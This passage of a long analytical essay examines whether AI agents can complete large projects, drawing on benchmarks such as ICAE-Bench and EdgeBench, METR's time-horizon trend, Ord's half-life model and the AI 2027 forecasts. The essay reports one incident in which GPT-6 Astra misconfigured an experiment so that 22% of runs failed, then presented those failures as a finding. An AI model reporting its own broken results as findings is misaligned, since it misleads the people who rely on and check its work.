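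The agent may ask up to 16 questions of a second model that plays the customer. This simulated customer can answer only from prepared notes on what the request left out, so it can't invent requirements or give away the tests. Each reply can cover up to three omitted points. The requests for the 50 smallest programs left out a little over 20 points on average, so 16 good questions would have been more than enough.

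Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the test cases, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 37.2%. They had uncovered 70% and 74% of the missing requirements, respectively. Depending on the model, between 1 and 13 of the 480 programs passed every case.

Missing information explains only part of this. When agents working on the 50 smallest programs were given every hidden answer at the start, attached to the vague request, four of the six models still did worse than with a properly organised specification. Letting the model GLM-5.1 ask 24 questions instead of 16 uncovered more requirements but lowered its score from 37% to 34%.

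Runnable examples helped far more. Agents could normally get sample inputs and outputs only by asking for them. When the researchers gave GLM-5.1 the same examples as ready-made test files in its folder, its score on the small programs rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The model uncovered slightly fewer of the missing requirements than before, so the gain didn't come from asking better questions.

This result supports Greenblatt's distinction and is the closest thing to a direct test of it. The size of the effect is less certain. The files also showed the exact input format the program had to accept, and a program that gets the format wrong can fail every test. Some agents may never have asked for the examples, and the result comes from a single model.

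ICAE-Bench is also easier than working for a real customer in some respects and harder in others. The simulated customer has an answer ready for every requirement that the request left out and never changes its mind, while the owner of the bicycle shop may reply "I don't know, what do other shops do?" But the simulated customer gives only a stock reply to questions that its notes don't cover, which were 20% to 29% of the questions, depending on the model. The tests also require the original program's behaviour in every detail, so an agent that makes a different but sensible choice about something it didn't think to ask will lose marks, although a real customer might have been happy with it.

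### Judgement in late 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026 included tasks that people have to judge. Kinniment and colleagues had models rate philosophical arguments and design new ways of evaluating AI, which METR's researchers scored. The models rated the arguments less well than people did, and staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

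Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is consistent with the first finding if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would use. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

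METR's reports on individual models show similar weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had evaluated had managed. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, much as Greenblatt's agents had. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up, but limited this claim to tasks whose results can be verified.

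In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. They did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement.

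One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows what can happen when no test can check an agent's work. In a small experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. No test had failed and every command had worked, so the only warning was the odd result, which would probably have made an experienced researcher suspicious.

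The 65% doesn't mean models can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had handed it in. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a second round in November covered six newer models, and none met the employee standard. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores were among them, so even the best benchmark results did not guarantee acceptable work.

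A pass mark can hide a lot of progress on work like this. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that if each generation of models produces better research ideas than the last, but none good enough to use, people may feel that nothing is improving. Once models start to reach the mark, the pass rate can rise quickly, as it has on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects on which people judge agents' work against a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the gain isn't all due to the models themselves.

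### Does a missing oracle matter more than size?

For today's agents it probably does, at least over the range of sizes that researchers have tested. ICAE-Bench allows a rough comparison, because it has results for both. Its full set of programs averages about 35,500 lines, some 36 times the average for the 50 smallest. The five better models scored between 10 and 18 points lower on the full set than on the small programs, and GLM-5.1 lost 13. Adding runnable examples had raised GLM-5.1's score by 24 points with no change in the programs at all. (A few enormous programs inflate the average of the full set, so the typical difference in size is smaller than 36 times.)

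Other results support the same conclusion. Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 61,000-line program in MirrorCode, where it could see most of the tests, but couldn't fully rebuild even the 212-line program in ProgramBench, where it could see none. In METR's first study of real projects, the agent produced nothing that was ready to use, even though the tasks took people only 1.3 hours on average.

The main evidence against this view comes from tasks that are easy to check but still too hard for agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. An experiment can show how well such a method works, yet the best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. As with Greenblatt's third task, the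 agents seem to have lacked good ideas.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* also gives some reason for doubt. It tested the explanations its author considered most popular for why AI finds some of METR's tasks easier than others, and found little signal. But a program can score nearly all of METR's original tasks, so they don't vary much in how easy they are to check and are a poor test of whether ease of checking affects AI performance.

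People also do worse without an oracle. Much of the evidence compares agents with and without feedback, and neither ICAE-Bench nor ProgramBench had people attempt the same programs. A human programmer with 16 questions and no examples might also have built something that failed most of the tests. The comparisons with a human standard, from METR's maintainers, Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index, show agents falling short on work that professionals routinely complete. None of these comparisons varied task length while keeping everything else the same.

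The lack of an oracle therefore predicts where current agents fall below professional standards better than task length does, but the underlying weakness is in their judgment. Without tests, an experienced programmer can still notice that a result looks wrong, guess what the customer would want, or decide that a question is worth asking the customer. Agents are worse at this, but good tests let them succeed anyway. If they learn to write tests that cover what a customer cares about, many tasks will move into Greenblatt's first group without the customer having to specify anything more.

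## Can the trend in task length be extended to whole projects?

If METR's trend continues, agents will have an even chance of finishing a month-long project in about August 2027 and a year-long one in about October 2028. But the trend is based almost entirely on much shorter tasks, and curves that fit the data on those tasks about equally well give very different odds for a month-long project.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

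Getting from 27 hours to T hours takes log₂(T/27) doublings. A 160-hour project (four weeks' work for one person) is 2.6 doublings away, and a 2,000-hour project (about a year's work) is 6.2. When the trend would reach these lengths depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the period from 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives 4.8 months on a separate set of machine-learning problems.

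| Doubling time | Source | Wait for 160 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's older tasks, models since 2024 | 7 months | 18 months |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | 9 months | 22 months |
| 131 days | METR's older tasks, models since 2023 | 11 months | 27 months |
| 4.8 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 12 months | 30 months |
| 196 days | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 17 months | 40 months |

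Extending the trend by a year has worked fairly well. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for task length at the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the table isn't yet a forecast for whole projects, because it assumes that the doubling time stays the same and that a year-long project is just a longer version of METR's tasks.

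### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR can locate an agent's 50% horizon only if the agent fails a good number of tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged suite of 228 tasks had 31 of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. None was longer than 30 hours. An agent that passed nearly all of them would get much the same results whether its horizon was 30 hours or 100. The suite therefore could not reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours.

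The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The fitted curve also gives odd results near the end of the suite. In a March 2026 note, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this strictly improved the agent's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the slope gentler, and the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

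The November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. These lengths are estimates too, and timing people instead would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and cost more than $1 million. For 2,000-hour projects, the same timing would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years, and cost over $60 million at the same rate.

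Researchers will therefore probably have to estimate the human time for most year-long projects. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A fourfold error equals two doublings in task length, or about seven months of progress at the current pace.

### Which parts of the trend are robust?

METR's calculation treats the time each task takes a human as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. If the times for all the tasks were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. Taking people's failed attempts into account would raise them by 28 to 47%.

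The doubling time is more stable because many errors affect every agent alike. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every agent's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length would affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such error, which would arise if METR's stronger testers had attempted the harder tasks. The longest tasks would then take a typical professional longer than METR estimates, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

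An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would move the projected dates by only a little over four months. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 3.6 months would move the date for a year-long project back by 18 months, so the growth rate matters much more than the starting point.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. ErnestScribbler's reassuring result came from varying the human times, so it doesn't address the choice of tasks.

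METR's March note also identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the leading models' 50% horizons as well, because METR is likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest. One correction lowered these horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

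Using a different set of tasks can change the result more than any of these corrections. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at 37.7 hours, three times METR's figure.

### Equal multiples aren't equal steps

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 using splines, which are flexible curves fitted to the data. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but that the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

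Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that task horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that there is no reason to expect the trend to continue for tasks longer than the current ones. If a year-long project needs much the same skills as a month-long one, difficulty might barely rise between them, and agents would progress quickly from one to the other. If the longer project also needs good judgement about what to build, difficulty might rise steeply and the trend could stall.

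*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" is therefore partly a claim about the scale. This objection is right, but it weakens a forecast about projects less than one about intelligence. The bicycle shop's owner wants to know whether an agent can finish a 160-hour job, and the answer doesn't depend on whether each doubling in task length was an equal improvement in capability.

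### Ord's half-life model

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model that is much more pessimistic about long projects. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, measured in human time. If it gets through each hour with probability q, it gets through t hours with probability q^t. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, its chance of success is

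p = 0.5^(t/h)

This is how radioactive atoms decay, so h is the agent's half-life. A half-life of 27 hours corresponds to a 2.5% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour. The agent succeeds at 25% of 54-hour tasks, 12.5% of 81-hour tasks, and 1.6% of 160-hour projects. It has practically no chance of completing a 2,000-hour project.

METR's logistic curve can match this model at 27 hours and still give much higher chances of success on longer projects. With β = 1, it gives a 14% chance of success at 160 hours. Results near the horizon can't easily show which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to AI models' results on mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

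### Can an agent escape the decay by repairing its mistakes?

A mistake ruins a project only if the agent fails to repair it. If an agent with a 27-hour half-life learned to repair nine in ten of the mistakes that now ruin its work, its half-life would rise to 270 hours, giving it a 66% chance of finishing a 160-hour project.

Its chance of success would still decay exponentially, but more slowly. An agent can avoid this decay only if the chance of an unrepaired mistake stops growing as the project gets longer. A reliable check of the finished program could achieve this. If the agent can always tell that something is wrong, find the cause and fix it, a longer project takes more work but isn't more likely to fail.

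This argument is also a reason to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Suppose successive generations of agents fail to repair 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of their mistakes. The half-life is inversely proportional to that share, so it grows by a third, then by half, then doubles. Another drop of 10 percentage points would make it infinite, and the agent could finish a project of any length. But the last few mistakes are probably the hardest to notice, so progress might slow well before that point.

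The measured trend has sped up since the early 2020s, but shows no clear sign of speeding up further. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days, or about 3.6 months. That matches the November 2026 figure, although the tasks are different.

A predicted slowdown has not happened either. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, described growth of about tenfold a year. It predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. In November, the pace was still about tenfold a year.

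### Which pattern fits the data?

The data suggest a slower decline than Ord's model predicts, at least when agents can check their work. The best evidence comes from repeated attempts at the same task. If failures were mostly random slips, an agent would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Using METR's curve and assuming independent attempts, Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of sets of attempts should be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. An agent's success therefore depends a lot on the particular task, not just on its length.

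Variation in half-life between projects makes a large difference to success on long ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 7 hours on half of all projects and 270 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate on 27-hour projects is 50%, the same as for an agent with a single half-life of 27 hours. On 160-hour projects, it fails nearly all of the first kind but still completes two thirds of the second.

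| Human time | Single half-life of 27 hours | METR's curve with β = 1 | Half-lives of 7 and 270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 1.6% | 14% | 33% |
| 2,000 hours | practically zero | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The gap between agents' 80% and 50% horizons is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. It was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 10% for Opus 4.6, so their success rates fell more gradually as tasks got longer than the model predicts. But much of the gap for Opus 4.6 comes from its failures on very easy tasks. When METR replaced these with successes, the 80% horizon rose to a little over two hours and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, which makes the ratio about 25%.

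METR also tried a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times. It includes Ord's model as a special case but allows the risk of failure to fall as the work goes on. It predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. No task was longer than 30 hours, so those results can't show which curve is right for a month-long project.

The large builds support the argument about repair. If each of the 29,511 theorems in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an unrepaired mistake, the proof would almost certainly have been wrong. Lean's checks prevented mistakes from going unrepaired. Ord's model may be more accurate for projects with weaker checks, but nobody has enough data on long projects of that kind to say.

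### EdgeBench and longer running times

METR's horizons measure task length in human time, so they don't show whether an agent does better when it runs for longer. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, measures this directly. It has 134 tasks, 36 of them in systems and software engineering. Recorded expert effort averages 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. Five models each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours per attempt. They could test their work locally and submit it to a separate judge for feedback.

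Averaged over all the tasks, the score followed a curve much like METR's, with running time t in place of task length:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling that the agent's score approaches but never exceeds, however long it runs, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. If t_mid were four hours and β were 1, an agent would reach half of its maximum after four hours, 75% after 12 and 90% after 36. Each further gain takes longer than the last.

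The curve fitted closely, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model (1 is a perfect fit). A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within about one point out of 100. The fit remained good on runs of 28 hours (80 tasks) and 72 hours (18 tasks). But three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, so the data don't single out this formula. The formula also describes only average progress, since progress on a single task could stall for hours and then jump.

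In *EdgeBench*, agents kept improving for up to three days, which is good evidence that mistakes don't have to pile up until the work fails. One continuous run did better than several independent attempts, as one would expect if agents build on what they have learned. However, the benchmark plots the best score so far, so the curve can't fall even if an agent later ruins its program. The judge's feedback also makes mistakes easier to correct than in many real projects.

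*EdgeBench* also reports that the learning speed of new models has doubled roughly every three months since September 2025. METR's time horizons have grown at close to the same rate, but a model that learns twice as fast doesn't necessarily have twice the time horizon.

### Does the trend hold for work inside companies?

Companies' own records suggest a much lower starting point. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is plausible because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes, METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context.

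The exact ratios are much less reliable, because the horizons are Naam's reconstructions from an index that combines many benchmarks, not METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If just over a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach an 80% success rate.

If the true gap were a constant factor of 33, or about five doublings, then at the current pace agents would reach a given horizon on company work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extended METR trend would predict, which would lengthen the delay.

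## How have forecasters used the difficulties of large projects?

Forecasters have used the difficulties of large projects to estimate when AI could take over programming at the companies that develop it. In the most detailed attempt, from April 2025, the forecasters listed the difficulties, guessed how many months AI developers would need to overcome each one, and added up the months. Later forecasts mostly dropped the list, and their dates depend more on how quickly AI speeds up its own development than on the size of any single difficulty.

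### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of AI overtaking people. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any programming task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers. People might still choose which experiments to run.

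The supplement's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks from METR. People typically score 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in April 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic treated 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, as the score at which AI would saturate the benchmark. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

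An agent with that score would still be a long way from working on a large project. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines, and the agent can check its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore defined a series of milestones, each adding one requirement to all the earlier ones. The table shows median estimates of the months between milestones, at the pace of AI progress in 2024. The last column comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

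| What the agent must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks: changing up to 10,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: changing over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback: no tests and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
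| The particular projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The gap for long tasks is supported by the most data. Lifland expected an agent that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours, and estimated that about 90 hours was required. Closing that gap takes about five doublings, or 15 months if each takes three months. The full simulation, which allows for wide uncertainty in all these numbers, gives 18 months.

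For engineering complexity, Lifland guessed that the larger files and changes were equivalent to making the whole task four times as big, which is two doublings. At three months each, these would take six months. Lifland then halved this to three months because only the amount of code would grow, not every kind of difficulty.

The estimate for missing feedback is rougher. Lifland guessed that removing an agent's intermediate feedback, including the chance to make several attempts and keep the best, would set it back by 1 to 18 months. Lifland multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real projects can be much vaguer, then kept only 10 to 50% of the result because an agent that can finish huge projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. The final 80% range is 0.8 to 45 months, a 56-fold spread. Jurkovic's written reasoning points to a gap of 6 to 12 months, but the median in the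 table is 3 months.

### How the months become a date

The simulation draws a random value for each gap, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. The median total is higher than the sum of the medians, because a few gaps may take very long. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 20 months, so each has a median of 3 months. The median total is 21 months, because there is a 56% chance that at least one gap takes 20. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps tend to be large or small together, which weakens this effect.

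The simulation then shortens the total, because AI should speed up AI research. Lifland's median guess was that algorithms would be improving 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived. Without the assumed speedup, Lifland's median date would be about four years later.

The method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for things outside the model, such as wars and regulation, they moved these to 2030, 2028 and 2033. The ranges were very wide; Lifland's 80% range for the model alone ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

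### FutureSearch's dissent

The three gaps that most resemble the classic difficulties of large projects are complexity, missing feedback and interacting projects. They account for 31 of FutureSearch's months but only 10 of Lifland's, which explains about two thirds of the difference between their totals.

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained that FutureSearch's biggest disagreement was about missing feedback. If a task takes people six months, developers may need about that long to produce training examples for it or to check an agent's attempts. FutureSearch also thought that a 20,000-line change to a huge program differs in kind from a small change, so nobody should extrapolate from one to the other with much confidence. Schwarz's top candidate for a difficulty the list might have missed was communication between agents, such as deciding who does which part and how to put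 the parts together.

Results since then support FutureSearch's ranking of the difficulties, though not necessarily its dates. Agents have built a large compiler with the help of good tests, while one model did much worse on ICAE-Bench without runnable examples, even on small programs. Communication between agents has also been a problem. The results also cast doubt on the fixed order of the milestones, because agents have had some success with very large programs before becoming reliable on month-long tasks, which the list puts first.

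Nobody can yet say whether the gap estimates were right, because Lifland's median date for saturating RE-Bench was around the start of 2027 and most of the gaps were expected to come after that.

### What did the critics find?

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the forecast's code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to an assumption about time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40 to 45% chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

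4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, no matter how short it starts. One reader tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026.

titotal also found that the simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had set the saturation dates by hand, and the curve itself depended on an assumed maximum score of 2.0. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never have reached the required 1.5. As for the gaps, titotal's main complaint was that nobody can check guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet.

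*Comments on AI 2027* raised a related objection, that people are bad at predicting which skills a job needs, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One of the forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real programming work, but accepted the warning. The forecast's allowance for overlooked difficulties is meant to cover this problem, but the size of that allowance is a pure guess.

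Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench. Their longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, reports that fixing a bug titotal had found in the calculation of AI's speed-up delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. With all the corrections, including some from another critic, the median arrival date in their simpler model, which only extends the time-horizon trend, moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The median from the gaps method moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

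They kept faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. They also argued that very long tasks all need much the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. These are decent arguments that growth will speed up eventually, but they don't justify a particular curve, and Lifland conceded that the choice was fairly arbitrary. They defended publishing a flawed model by saying that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone.

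### What the AI Futures Model kept and dropped

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of the methods it had used for *AI 2027* with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. It kept METR's time horizons, the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth, and the feedback from AI to AI research. It used a single number, the time horizon an agent would need before it could replace programmers, to account for complexity, missing feedback and interacting projects, instead of estimating each separately.

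The milestone also changed, to an "automated coder", which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Under the old list of difficulties, a forecaster with the same impression would have had to decide which difficulty had become easier.

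The single number didn't make the forecast more robust. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and eight in its own. One of the 33, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasters came to share this worry. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the date. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extends "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is now u, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait until it reaches 20 is

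d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, with an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The table shows how the wait for an automated coder from August 2026 changes with other values from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 months |
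| 2 | 3.5 months (adjusted trend in Anthropic's staff surveys) | 15 months |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey in April) | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months |

Forecasters using this method don't need to list what agents can't do, because each remaining difficulty already reduces today's uplift. But the method works only if agents overcome the last difficulties as smoothly as the earlier ones. Halstead suggested that it could fail if judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill and come to limit the whole trend.

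### The November 2026 forecast

By November the group was mostly forecasting a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

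They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-times speedup, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

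The dates depend on the 1.7 estimate, which is uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's central estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. But other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's effect between about 1.1 and 2.5. The scores also come mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable results. If agents are improving more slowly at work that is hard to check, the scores overstate how close agents are to replacing researchers.

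The group's earlier grading of *AI 2027* is another reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August they put it at 70 to 90%. But the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, on their own February estimate, AI's effect on progress (uplift) had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that data centres and benchmark scores had pulled up the average. In November, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Either uplift rose very suddenly or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong.

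### Greenblatt on tasks that are easy to check

In April 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of the year, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Even on those tasks, Greenblatt expected a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

No one has measured the 50% horizon on such tasks, so the forecast is hard to grade. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that agents can sometimes do years of checkable work, but a 50% horizon requires them to succeed on half of such projects. Greenblatt guessed that this horizon is about 20 times METR's, which would put it at 540 hours, or about three months of work, based on November's 27 hours. A horizon of a full year would require a ratio of 74. Greenblatt thought a ratio well above 100 was plausible. METR's new tasks are themselves checkable, so multiplying their horizon by 20 may not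 be appropriate. On the public evidence, "months to years" looks safer than "years to decades".

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt called it unlikely that agents would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Surprising results on checkable tasks later helped raise his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

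The estimate stayed below 30% because, as Redwood Research explains, much of AI research isn't easy to check. An agent can test an optimised version of an experiment against a slow version that is known to work, but it can't cheaply test a change to a full-scale training run. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Greenblatt calls this skill taste. In April he thought that, at the current rate, agents were at least several years from matching top experts at it, but that fast agents with mediocre taste could still speed up research a lot.

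### Cotra on splitting up long projects

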